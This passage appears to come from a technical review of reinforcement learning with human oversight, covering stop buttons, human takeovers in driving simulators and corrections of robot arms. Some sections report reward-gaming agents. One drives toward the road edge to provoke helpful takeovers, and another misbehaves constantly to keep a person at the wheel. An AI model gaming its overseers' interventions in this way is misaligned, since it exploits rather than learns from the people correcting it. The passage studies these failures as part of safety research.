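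Their method, MBHI, learns to predict how each action changes the state. Before the agent acts, the program simulates several steps of its current policy, and the blocker checks each step. If any step looks too dangerous, a planner chooses a different action while there is still time. MBHI had almost no catastrophes with either puck and far fewer than the 2017 scheme on the harder tasks. The simulation must run far enough ahead to cover the braking distance, so whoever sets it up must know that distance.

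### Learning from a stop signal

An overseer who sees that an agent is heading toward danger can press a stop button even without knowing which action would be safe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats emergency stops as supplementary feedback because they are not enough to learn a reward function. But an agent that already has a reward function only needs to learn the safety constraints.

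Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023) develop this idea in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. A stop returns the agent to its starting position. The difficulty is that people press the button before the harm occurs, so the state in which the agent stops may itself be perfectly safe. The researchers therefore model the probability of a stop in state s as

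P(stop) = 1 − exp(−αD(s)),

where D(s) is the total cost the person expects if the agent carries on. A cost t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its full value, with γ between 0 and 1. Higher values of α and γ describe a more cautious person. The table shows the probability of a stop when α = 1 and the agent is certain to cross a hazard with a cost of 1, for one step only.

| Steps until the hazard | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.98 |
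|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 62% |
| 10 | 10% | 56% |
| 20 | 1% | 49% |

If the first person stops the agent, the danger is probably close, while the second person may be reacting to something much further away. D(s) also depends on what the person thinks the agent will do, since she won't press the button if she trusts it to swerve.

The agent estimates a penalty for each state from its stops and from the runs that nobody stopped, then subtracts this penalty from its reward. Poletti and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym with five fixed hazards and a simulated teacher, who gave feedback ten times in each of 100 rounds. The agent collected about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback and also did better on safety. However, the teacher followed the same formula that the agent used to interpret the stops, which is the easiest possible case for the method.

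To compare the formula with human behavior, the researchers asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of an agent and say whether and when they would stop it. In only three of the four videos with detailed results did at least one value of γ give a stopping time close to the volunteers' median. This supports the formula only modestly, because the agent would have to know the right γ for its own overseer.

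### Which of the 2017 remedies now exist

Saunders and colleagues suggested training blockers on less data as one of several ways to reduce the human time needed for oversight. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) did this in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* by collecting the human decisions while the agent planned with a learned model of its environment. After 1,000 labelled steps on a small island surrounded by water, their blocker was 89% accurate and caught every dangerous action in the test set. A blocker trained in the older way was 78% accurate and caught 96%. The better blocker still missed some dangerous actions during training, and its agent entered the water 22 times, compared with 157 times for a standard agent with a blocker.

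*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presented a system that lets agents learn about dangers without experiencing them. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a virtual arena while trying not to fall off its edge, and a neural network learned from their recordings to generate video of what would happen next. One contractor then spent ten hours rating generated videos, including dangerous scenes, by drawing a curve of how good or bad each moment was.

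The resulting agent ate two of the three apples in the arena on average. A standard agent ate all three, but only after at least 900 falls. Training the new agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them by the contractors. The method works less well when there is no warning of danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where one movement of the gripper is enough to go from safe to unsafe.

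Robotics researchers have since taken up the same idea. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot actions, inside a learned video simulator. On the easier level of a robot benchmark, its rate of runs that were both safe and successful was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. On the harder level, which it had not trained on, it was only competitive with the strongest method that used no learned simulator.

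A third proposal was that an overseer who blocks an action could also show what made it dangerous, so that the blocker needs fewer examples. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) let people mark the objects in an image that mattered for their judgement. The program then makes copies of the image with everything else blurred, and the agent learns to ignore the blurred parts. This reduced the number of human judgements needed by more than 30% in some games.

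The marking took little extra effort. In half an hour, people gave 2,026 judgements with explanations, compared with 2,405 without. But the judgements were about how well the agent played rather than whether it caused a catastrophe, and in most of the experiments they came from a script rather than from people. Marking the coyote might have helped the Road Runner blocker recognise it in an unusual corner, but Guan and colleagues did not test anything like that.

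Selective querying, in which the agent calls the overseer only when it needs her, could save the most time, but it is also the riskiest remedy because nobody is watching when the agent fails to call. Saunders and colleagues required that such a system never miss a new kind of danger. Kenton and colleagues tested disagreement among five copies of an agent as the trigger, in a game where the agent must jump over lava. Disagreement helped to predict a fall one step ahead but was less useful ten steps ahead. A one-step warning would come too late, because the agent cannot change course in mid-air.

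In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent's average performance can approach a mentor's while the agent asks her what she would do less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreversible. The proof assumes that the agent can tell how similar two states are and that the mentor's advice in one state remains roughly valid in similar ones.

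The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The bound on the agent's average shortfall shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, but about four million times as many when n is 10. A camera image has thousands of dimensions. However, an agent might do much better in practice than this worst case.

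One practical method uses a person's interventions to teach the agent when to ask for help. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) first have a person continuously supervise a simulated car. A network learns to predict how likely the person is to step in, and the car then asks for help whenever that likelihood is high. It asks less often as its driving becomes more like the person's. In one example, the car in front turned suddenly, and the network predicted the need for help while a method based on the agent's uncertainty did not. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over an uncertainty-based method in the burden of takeovers on the person and in learning efficiency. This shows that the method saves labour, but not that the car would ask for help before every new danger. The car also learned only by copying the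 person's driving, without a reward.

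## Human takeovers in training self-driving agents

A trained blocker can stop a dangerous move, but the car still has to do something else. A person who takes the wheel prevents the accident and also shows the agent the right action in a situation it could not handle. The main argument for learning from takeovers is that they focus the person's effort on the agent's own mistakes.

Recordings of good driving contain few examples of recovering from errors. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained an agent to imitate an hour of simulated driving by a person who reached the destination in 98% of runs. On unfamiliar roads, the agent reached the destination in 1% of runs. Small errors soon put an imitating agent in positions that the person never got into, so the recording has no example of how to recover from them.

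Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) trains an agent in the MetaDrive simulator while a person keeps her hands on a steering wheel. She takes over by pressing a paddle beside the wheel, then steers and brakes until the danger has passed. The agent never receives a reward or a safety cost. One person supervised each experiment.

### How HACO learns from a takeover

HACO trains the policy to maximise the sum of a proxy value and an exploration bonus, minus an expected intervention cost.

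The proxy value is a learned score that replaces a reward. At every step of a takeover, training raises the score of the person's action and lowers the score of the action the agent wanted to take. Training also moves each action's score towards a slightly reduced version of the score available in the next state, so actions that lead to high-scoring states score higher too.

The exploration bonus rewards the policy for varying its actions. Without it, the agent would rarely reach states with high proxy values, and those values could not spread to earlier states.

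The intervention cost discourages the agent from provoking takeovers. It equals 1 minus the cosine similarity between the agent's action and the person's, which measures whether the two point in the same direction. An action here is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration, as in these examples:

| Agent's action | Person's action | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, straight ahead | Brake, straight ahead | 2 |
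| Steer right, constant speed | Brake, straight ahead | 1 |
| Brake gently | Brake hard | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness of the cost, which is zero even when the agent brakes far too gently. The proxy value has to correct that mistake. HACO assigns the cost only at the first step of a takeover, because the agent's action at that step triggered it. A second network predicts the total future cost, so the agent can also learn to avoid actions that lead to a takeover later.

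### Summoning help and standing still

Li and colleagues tested what each part contributes by changing one thing at a time and then letting the agent drive alone on new roads.

| Version | Return | Violations per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HACO | 349 | 0.79 | 83% |
| No intervention cost | 85 | 1.07 | 0% |
| Flat cost of 1 per takeover | 23 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Rarer, longer takeovers | 220 | 0.87 | 40% |

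When trained without the intervention cost, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road. The proxy value reflects how the agent and person drive together, and during training, heading for the edge made the person take over and drive well. The agent had learned to exploit these takeovers, so it left the road in the test, where there was no one to take over.

With a flat cost, the agent stayed at its starting point and had the fewest violations in the table. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of movement to slow human reactions. By the time the person takes over, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a flat cost then penalizes the correction. The cosine cost is close to zero in that case because the agent's and the person's actions are similar.

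The agent also learned much better from frequent short takeovers than from occasional long ones. However, each variant had only one training run, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

*Learning from Human Driving* (2026) describes a system that copies human drivers and learns to predict when they would take over. Limiting human intervention to 1,500 frames lowered its performance considerably, possibly below that of the baseline driving model. The paper suggests this is because so little data leads to wrong predictions about takeovers.

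### Safer training, but not safer driving afterwards

The main comparison used 50 scenes for training and 50 others for testing. HG-DAgger and intervention weighted regression (IWR) also learn from human takeovers, but only by imitation. IWR gives the takeover steps extra weight. The comparison also included soft actor-critic (SAC), with either a fixed penalty for crashes or the Lagrangian method.

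| Method | Training steps | Training-time violations | Test-time violations per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.73 | 82% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 0.72 | 73% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 1.18 | 51% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 2.38 | 4% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 3.39 | 64% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |
| Person driving | – | – | 0.16 | 98% |

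HACO had about 30 violations over its whole training, against 1,840 for SAC-Lagrangian. Most of this sixtyfold difference comes from faster learning, since HACO needed only 3% as many steps. Per 1,000 steps, HACO had 1.0 violation and SAC-Lagrangian had 1.8. This per-step comparison slightly understates HACO's advantage, because SAC-Lagrangian's average includes the long period after it had learned to drive.

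When the agents drove alone after training, HACO was no safer than SAC-Lagrangian and had about five times as many violations as the person who taught it. Its demonstrated advantages are therefore safer training and faster learning. Training took only about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, taking over less often as the agent improved. The person did not prevent every crash, and Li and colleagues prove a bound on training violations that depends on the person's error rates.

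They repeated the experiment in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, with images as input. After 8,000 steps in one town, HACO reached the destination in 35% of runs in another town, the same as a PPO agent after 500,000 steps. Both agents still drove poorly, but HACO had 11.8 violations per run while PPO had 80.8.

HACO's agents also drive too cautiously. The human demonstrations come largely from emergencies, in which the person taking over usually slows the car down. From this braking, the agents learn to drive slowly and to give way too often at intersections, which can be a nuisance in ordinary driving.

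### Getting more from each takeover

Most training steps contain no takeover and so carry no direct information about what the person wants. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe a simpler way to use those steps. Their method, PVP, dates from 2023 and also relies on human supervisors. It gives the person's action a target value of 1 and the overruled action a target of −1, by minimising

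(Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_agent) + 1)².

This expands to include the same difference between the two scores that HACO minimises, plus the square of each score. The squares give both scores a definite target, whereas HACO's difference alone could keep growing.

PVP then spreads these values to the unlabelled steps. It moves each action's value towards γ times the best value available in the next state, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, an action that leads directly to a state with a value of 1 has a value of 0.99, and an action ten steps away has a value of about 0.90. PVP has no separate intervention cost.

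Peng and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler method, giving the agent a reward of 1 whenever the person was driving, but the agent learned nothing useful however much help it got. Rewards add up over time, so it collected the most reward by misbehaving constantly to keep the person at the wheel. They could not offset this with a reward of −1 for overruled actions, because the car never carried out those actions and nobody knew where they would have led. A target value avoids the problem because a longer takeover does not raise it above 1.

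PVP worked with a gamepad, a steering wheel and a keyboard, and its tasks included driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In a user study, it performed better than other takeover methods, and people found it easier to work with.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, apply each takeover to states that the agent has not reached yet. Their method, PPL, works as follows:

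1. A program predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it repeats its current action.
2. The screen shows this path to the person, who takes over if it ends in a crash or off the road.
3. The program assumes that she would prefer her action to the agent's in the current state and in each of the first L predicted states.
4. The policy learns to imitate her driving and, at the predicted states, to make her action more likely than the agent's.

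If the preference horizon L is too short, the agent learns little about dangerous states further along the path, but if it is too long, the human's action no longer suits the later states. For example, a gentle swerve that clears a traffic cone 15 metres ahead doesn't help one metre from the cone. In MetaDrive, the success rate rose as L went from 2 to 4 and eventually fell at larger values. Four steps last 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 5.6 metres.

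When people supervised, PPL learned faster than the earlier methods. Each method had 10,000 training steps. In ThriftyDAgger, the agent decides when to ask for help.

| Method | Steps driven by the person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |

HACO's earlier 83% took three times as many steps as its 11% here, so the two results do not contradict each other. The table compares how fast the methods learn, not the best result each can reach.

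In the ablations, a policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian replaced the person. PPL succeeded in 81% of runs with this artificial expert, but in only 42% when it imitated the expert without the preferences at predicted states. It still succeeded in 78% of runs when the predictions came from a crude model that treats all other traffic as stationary. This is encouraging for real cars, which cannot run a perfect simulator ahead of time. But Cai and colleagues tested PPL only in simulation, and they assume that the expert always knows the best correction.

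### A real vehicle on campus roads

PVP's successor H-DSAC has trained a real vehicle. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, combine PVP with a network that predicts a range of possible values for each action instead of a single value. Training pulls this range towards 1 for the person's actions and towards −1 for the actions they overruled.

They first tested it in MetaDrive with human supervisors. DSAC is the underlying algorithm without human help, and CQL learns only from recorded data.

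| Method | Steps driven by a person | Total steps | Training-time violations | Test return | Test-time violations per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | – | 1,000,000 | 7,940 | 350 | 1.00 | 73% |
| PPO | – | 1,000,000 | 45,120 | 279 | 3.92 | 44% |
| DSAC | – | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 349 | 0.47 | 77% |
| CQL | 50,000 | – | – | 93 | 1.45 | 9% |
| Plain imitation | 50,000 | – | – | 59 | 0.12 | 0% |
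| HG-DAgger | 34,900 | 50,000 | 56 | 142 | 2.10 | 30% |
| IWR | 37,100 | 50,000 | 49 | 330 | 4.00 | 70% |
| PVP | 15,700 | 50,000 | 34 | 338 | 0.65 | 80% |
| H-DSAC | 14,800 | 50,000 | 32 | 353 | 0.31 | 83% |
| Person driving | 50,000 | – | 23 | 378 | 0.39 | 97% |

A person who drove all 50,000 steps had 23 violations, so training H-DSAC under supervision added only about nine. H-DSAC's success rate was within the normal variation of PVP's, but H-DSAC had about half as many violations in testing. Unlike HACO, it was also safer in testing than the agents trained without people. The comparison does not include a Lagrangian method, so it does not show whether H-DSAC would be safer than an agent with a written cost function.

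The real vehicle drove on the campus of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. A human driver could take over at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Training lasted 100,000 steps at 10 steps a second, or a little under three hours.

At first the vehicle moved almost at random and the driver took over frequently. Between 10,000 and 40,000 steps it learned to drive straight, though its speed still fluctuated. Takeovers rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced harder situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete its route unaided.

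In testing, the policy stopped for a crossing pedestrian and handled a second route it had not trained on, including an intersection with heavy traffic. These drives show that a policy can learn on real roads in an afternoon. The paper gives no crash rate for the real vehicle, and a few successful drives are not enough to estimate one.

### When to take over

A supervisor who takes over too early prevents the agent from experiencing its mistakes, but waiting too long may make a crash unavoidable. Several papers from 2026 replace the supervisor's judgement about when to take over with a rule.

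*RoG-DAgger* (2026) uses a program that simulates the car's motion a short way ahead and takes over when emergency braking would no longer be enough but another manoeuvre still would be. Earlier methods triggered a takeover when they predicted a collision or when the agent and the expert disagreed, without checking whether a correction was necessary and still possible.

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-written cost based on following distance. The cost is zero if the gap to the nearest vehicle is at least 1.2 seconds of driving, and it rises to 1 as the gap closes. At 20 metres per second, a gap of 12 metres gives a cost of 0.5. When the cost exceeds a threshold, a teacher drives for the rest of the run. The teacher is a policy trained on a simpler highway task, not a person.

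The threshold rises when the teacher has recently driven less than a target share of the time, which gives the student more freedom. The method reduced crashes by 75% compared with PPO-Lagrangian and increased average speed by 6.9%. But a higher threshold itself makes takeovers rarer, which raises the threshold again, so the student can gain freedom without becoming safer.

The agent can also decide when to hand over control, as in the systems described earlier that call for help. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, base this decision on two numbers. "Fear" combines the predicted chance of a safety violation with the uncertainty of that prediction. "Curiosity" measures how badly the agent's model predicted the last change of state. The agent hands over control when fear exceeds a threshold, and high curiosity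 lowers that threshold. If the threshold can vary between 0.2 and 0.6, a fear of 0.4 leads to a handover in a very unfamiliar situation but not in a familiar one.

They tested this method, SAGE, on traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, with other cars altered to behave more dangerously. On 100 scenes not used in training, SAGE collided in 13.2% of runs, compared with 43.8% for ordinary SAC and 29.0% for an earlier method that also predicts danger. The expert was a separately trained policy. Neither competitor had one, so the comparison does not isolate the value of good timing.

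In another simulation, SAGE spent 1,000 runs on one route and then switched to another. Handovers increased after the switch and declined as the agent adapted. The competing methods had many more collisions. The expert was again a program, which had already trained on the new route. In a truly new situation, a designer would have no such program and would need a person. In a simulation where a pedestrian stepped out from behind a lorry, the expert was a policy trained on human driving and corrections. Hu and colleagues warn that damaged sensors or very unusual scenes could distort the fear signal and delay a handover.

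### Keeping value estimates sound under protection

A human takeover can mislead an agent about whether its own decisions were good. Suppose the agent proposes to squeeze past a parked van, a supervisor makes it wait instead, and the run ends well. If training credits the good outcome to the agent's proposal, the agent learns that squeezing past is a good idea.

*Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with H-DSAC, addresses this with a method called SOAR-Flow. Its supervisor is a safety filter, a separate program that checks each proposed action and alters any that would break a limit. The training data record both the proposed and the executed action. Rewards count only towards the value of the executed one, and the correction becomes an example for the policy to copy. As in HACO, a network predicts how much intervention an action will lead to later.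 The corrections influence the policy less as the predicted need for them falls, so that the agent can eventually find better solutions than the filter's.

A second difficulty is that an agent that starts from recorded driving and then improves through practice may overrate actions that are rare in its data. Training therefore pushes the estimated values of these actions down, but pushing too far would make the agent undervalue driving that already works. An earlier method, Cal-QL, stops pushing once a value falls to the return that the recorded behaviour earned. SOAR-Flow makes this cut-off gradual. If the predicted returns have a standard deviation of 10, the downward pressure is 84% of full strength when the estimate is 10 above the recorded return, 50% when they are equal, and 16% when the estimate is 10 below.

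In MetaDrive, an agent that learned from values alone, without the corrections, became worse than the imitation policy it started from. Its safe arrival rate without the filter was 42%, compared with 70% for the imitation policy. When the filter was on, it had to correct 37% of the agent's actions. The agent incurred only 18 units of safety cost during training, so the filter had largely hidden the decline. SOAR-Flow arrived safely in every test run without the filter and needed corrections in 0.7% of steps with it.

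On a real vehicle, the final policy also completed an unfamiliar corner with two obstacles in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 17 for the filter's own controller. However, someone has to specify the limits the filter enforces, such as the clearance from obstacles. SOAR-Flow therefore improves learning under given limits but does not infer them.

### Learning from the takeovers of deployed cars

Cars already on the road produce takeover records without special training sessions. But the drivers are not trying to teach, and their takeovers are often late or unnecessary. A model that copies a driver who brakes two seconds late for a pedestrian learns to brake just as late.

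Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, collected 11,162 takeovers by drivers and safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each record covers the 30 seconds before a takeover and the 30 seconds after it. Most of the takeovers concerned navigation, lane changes or obstacles. The researchers used them to improve the driving model in four steps:

1. Create alternative paths for each moment, by moving the driver's correction forward by between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds and by varying the plans that the model itself produced.
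2. Train a network to score these paths. It learns to favour paths close to recorded driving, but to give the recorded path a lower score in the six seconds before a takeover.
3. In those six seconds only, replace the recorded path with the best alternative if its score is clearly higher.
4. Train the part of the model that plans the car's path on the corrected records.

The model's own plans are included in case the driver was wrong to intervene or the correction would not fit the road if made earlier. On a sharply curved ramp, for instance, making the same turn too soon would take the car over the kerb.

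The researchers tested the updated model in 587 difficult scenes, which they had reconstructed from other takeover records so that the car could leave its recorded path.

| Scene | Original model | Copying the records | Corrected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
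| Junction | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Unprotected left turn | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All scenes | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Copying the takeovers directly improved the model overall but made it slightly worse in two of the five kinds of scene, while using the corrected records improved it in all five. In one scene, the original model braked too weakly and hit a pedestrian. The updated model braked earlier and harder and stopped in time.

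Limiting the replacement of recorded paths also helped. The full method replaced about 34% of the recorded paths in the six seconds before a takeover. When Ren and colleagues removed the limits, the share rose to 78% and the success rate fell by two percentage points. A wider choice of timings helped more. The success rate was 81% with all five shifts and 75% with only the half-second shift.

The surrounding traffic in these scenes follows its recorded path and does not react to the car, so the test is less reliable for cut-ins and left turns, where other drivers would normally respond. The updated model still failed in nearly one in five scenes, and in about half of the scenes where it had to pass an obstacle despite oncoming traffic.

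## Human corrections in training robots

Unlike a self-driving car, a robot arm has to touch objects to do its job, so the danger is usually too much force rather than contact itself. When an arm pushes a memory card into a computer, slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it half inserted. Most arms also move slowly enough for a person to step in before anything breaks, and they can simply stop, which a car on a motorway cannot do. Someone standing beside an arm can also nudge it in a better direction without taking over the whole task.

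But taking over a robotic hand can make it jerk and drop what it is holding, because an operator who controls it with a sensor glove rarely has her fingers in the same position as the robot's. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, prevent this by starting from the robot's pose and adding only the movement her fingers have made since she took control.

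Suppose a robot is lowering a glass towards a shelf and a person lifts its wrist. The robot could copy the lift in similar situations. It could instead treat the interruption as a penalty for what it did just before, and find its own way to avoid being interrupted. Or it could use the lift to estimate where the safety limit is, since the person probably wouldn't have intervened if there had been plenty of room. Copying requires the person's correction to be a good action in itself. Treating the interruption as a penalty requires only that the person intervene at the right time, and inferring a limit requires them to push in roughly the right direction before the robot has crossed it.

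### Copying corrections and improving on them

Pure copying is a weak method for robots because remote control is clumsy. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, treats corrections as mixed in quality for this reason. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use corrections as a starting point that the robot can improve on. Their system, HIL-SERL, has a reward for completing the task, unlike HACO and PVP, the takeover methods for driving. It works as follows:

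1. The operator records examples of success and failure, which train a classifier to recognise from camera images when the task is done. She also gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration store.
2. The robot practises, and she takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for a state it could not recover from.
3. Her corrected steps go into both the demonstration store and a second store for practice data. The robot's own steps go only into the practice store.
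4. Each round of training draws half its examples from each store, and the policy learns to choose actions that lead to success.

Storing corrections in both places gives them extra weight. If the demonstration store holds 4,000 steps and the practice store 20,000, training draws a corrected step six times as often as one of the robot's own. But the algorithm evaluates all steps by whether they lead to the reward, so it can abandon a clumsy correction once it finds something better.

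The operator also has to avoid repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success. Luo and colleagues warn that this makes the robot overestimate the value of its situation, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable.

Robots trained with HIL-SERL learned 12 tasks, including fitting computer parts, assembling an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard, and threading a timing belt over two pulleys. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, except for the timing belt, which took 6. Each policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. Imitation policies succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average, ranging from 2% on the timing belt to 95% on clipping a cable into place. The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies.

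Corrections mattered most on the difficult contact tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the success rate was 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task, though the robot still flipped an object in a pan every time. The operator gave no live corrections when the robot learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, because the movement was too fast to correct practically.

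### What HIL-SERL measures about safety

Luo and colleagues measure success, speed and the share of steps under human control, which fell to zero during training. They do not report counts of collisions, dropped parts or excessive forces. The falling intervention rate is at best indirect evidence of safety, because the operator intervenes when the robot isn't making progress as well as when there is danger.

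The reward also does not distinguish a run in which the robot misses the slot from one in which it bends the contact pins, since both receive zero reward. During the contact tasks, a hand-designed controller provides protection by making the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its target position. The controller limits the force by limiting how far away the target can be. If the spring pulls with 10 newtons per centimetre and the target can be at most 1 centimetre away, the arm presses with no more than about 10 newtons, whatever the policy chooses.

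The assembled computer started up, which Luo and colleagues take as evidence that training had not damaged its delicate parts, and this is an encouraging but informal check. The perfect test scores also leave some room for failure, since a robot that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 trials in a row.

*HiL-ResRL* (2026) gives the operator an emergency reset for dangerous states that she cannot correct. Using it ends the run and records a failure, so reaching such a state at least counts against the robot. The operator also watches for small violations of force limits.

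### Penalising the moment of intervention

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) drop both the task reward and the assumption that the person acts well. They argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it. For example, a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has noticed the danger, even though braking so late is a poor example to copy.

RLIF gives a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. Reinforcement learning then passes the penalty back to earlier steps, so the robot learns to avoid the actions that lead to a bad situation as well as the last one before the intervention. The person can control the robot for a few steps after intervening, but their actions don't have to be good.

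If the person stepped in only to prevent danger, a robot would earn the best possible score by staying still. The car in the HACO experiments did this when every takeover carried the same penalty. RLIF therefore needs a person who also steps in when the robot makes no progress. Its penalty then measures poor performance in general, so a designer could not reuse it as a safety cost.

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated experts of varying skill. In the well-timed version, the expert nearly always stepped in when a separate value function gave the robot's action a clearly lower value than the expert's. HG-DAgger imitates the corrections. A score of 100 matches a good reference policy.

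| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, well timed | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Rotating a pen | 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Rotating a pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker2d | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker2d | 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

When interventions were well timed, RLIF learned to walk well from an expert that could barely walk. With an excellent expert, it did no better than the expert, although it still beat standard HG-DAgger in the table. HG-DAgger with frequent random interventions scored 113 on Walker2d with the best expert, slightly more than RLIF.

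The timing in these tests came from a value function that could be much better than the expert's own actions. When the researchers made that function less accurate, RLIF's results got worse. Their theory has the same structure. Let A be how far the policy behind the expert's judgement falls short of the best possible one, and B how far the expert's actions do. RLIF's shortfall is then at most

min(A, B) + δε / (1 − γ),

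while the limit for imitation has B in place of min(A, B). Here δ is how much worse than the expert's action the robot's must be to trigger an intervention, ε is how often the learned policy departs from the expert's actions or judgement, and γ is the discount on future rewards. The theorem therefore helps most when someone judges well but acts badly.

Real people gave the interventions in two further tests. A robot arm learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, reaching a 100% success rate. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate. Luo and colleagues leave the safety of this kind of practice to future work.

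Yin and colleagues use the timing of interventions to warn the robot earlier. Their method, WHIRL, trains a network to predict whether the operator will be in control at the next step, then trains the policy to avoid actions with a high predicted chance of takeover. They keep the prediction out of the reward because it reflects the operator's habits as well as real danger, and including it would let those habits affect all the robot's estimates of future value.

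The operator in these experiments took over only when the robotic hand was about to leave its workspace or lose the object, so her interventions are a better measure of danger than those in RLIF. In tests without corrections, a run failed if the hand dropped the object, left its workspace or ran out of time. WHIRL picked up and placed an object in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 18 for a similar method without the predictive model. It opened a drawer in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 15 for the other method. By the end of training on the drawer, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps instead of 11.3%.

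One operator trained every policy once and knew which method she was supervising. Yin and colleagues add that the predictor might need recalibrating for a more cautious person.

### Narrowing down the limit with each push

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) infer the safety constraint itself in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*. Their robot uses model predictive control (MPC), meaning it plans several steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. The robot is given its task and a model of how its body moves, but not the safety constraint.

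Suppose a robot arm must stay below an unknown height between 0 and 100 centimetres. The first guess is 50. The task pulls the arm upwards, a penalty that grows near the guessed limit holds it back, and the two balance at 40. If a person pushes the arm down, she wants it lower than a limit of 50 would require, so the true limit must be below 50. The method also assumes that she pushes before the arm crosses the limit, so the limit must be above 40. This one push narrows the range from 100 centimetres to 10, and the next guess is 45. An upward push would have put the limit between 50 and 100.

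The full method applies the same reasoning to several unknown numbers at once. It scores a planned trajectory ξ by

g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ),

and treats the plan as safe if g is at most zero. The designer chooses the features φ, such as how close the gripper comes to certain points, and the robot learns the weights θ. Planning minimises B = J − γ ln(−g), where J is the cost of doing the task badly and the second term rises steeply near the limit. Here γ sets the strength of that term. Learning repeats four steps:

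1. Take the set Θ of weights that are still possible, and find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. Use the weights at its centre to plan.
2. Carry out the plan until the person pushes the robot, and record only the direction a of the push.
3. Discard all weights for which the push would have raised B, and all weights for which the plan was already unsafe.
4. Plan again with the centre of the remaining set.

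In symbols, the third step is

Θᵢ = Θᵢ₋₁ ∩ {θ : a · ∇B(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 and g(ξ) < 0}.

Each condition cuts the set along a flat plane, and the first cut always passes through the robot's current guess. Because that guess lies near the middle, even an unhelpful push removes a sizeable piece. Xie and colleagues put the loss at 1/r of the volume or more, which limits the number of corrections to

K = ln(V_ok / V₀) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up.

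V₀ is the volume of the initial set, and V_ok is the volume of a ball of weights that would satisfy the person. The rate is slightly optimistic for two weights, since a line through the centre of a triangle can leave five-ninths of its area.

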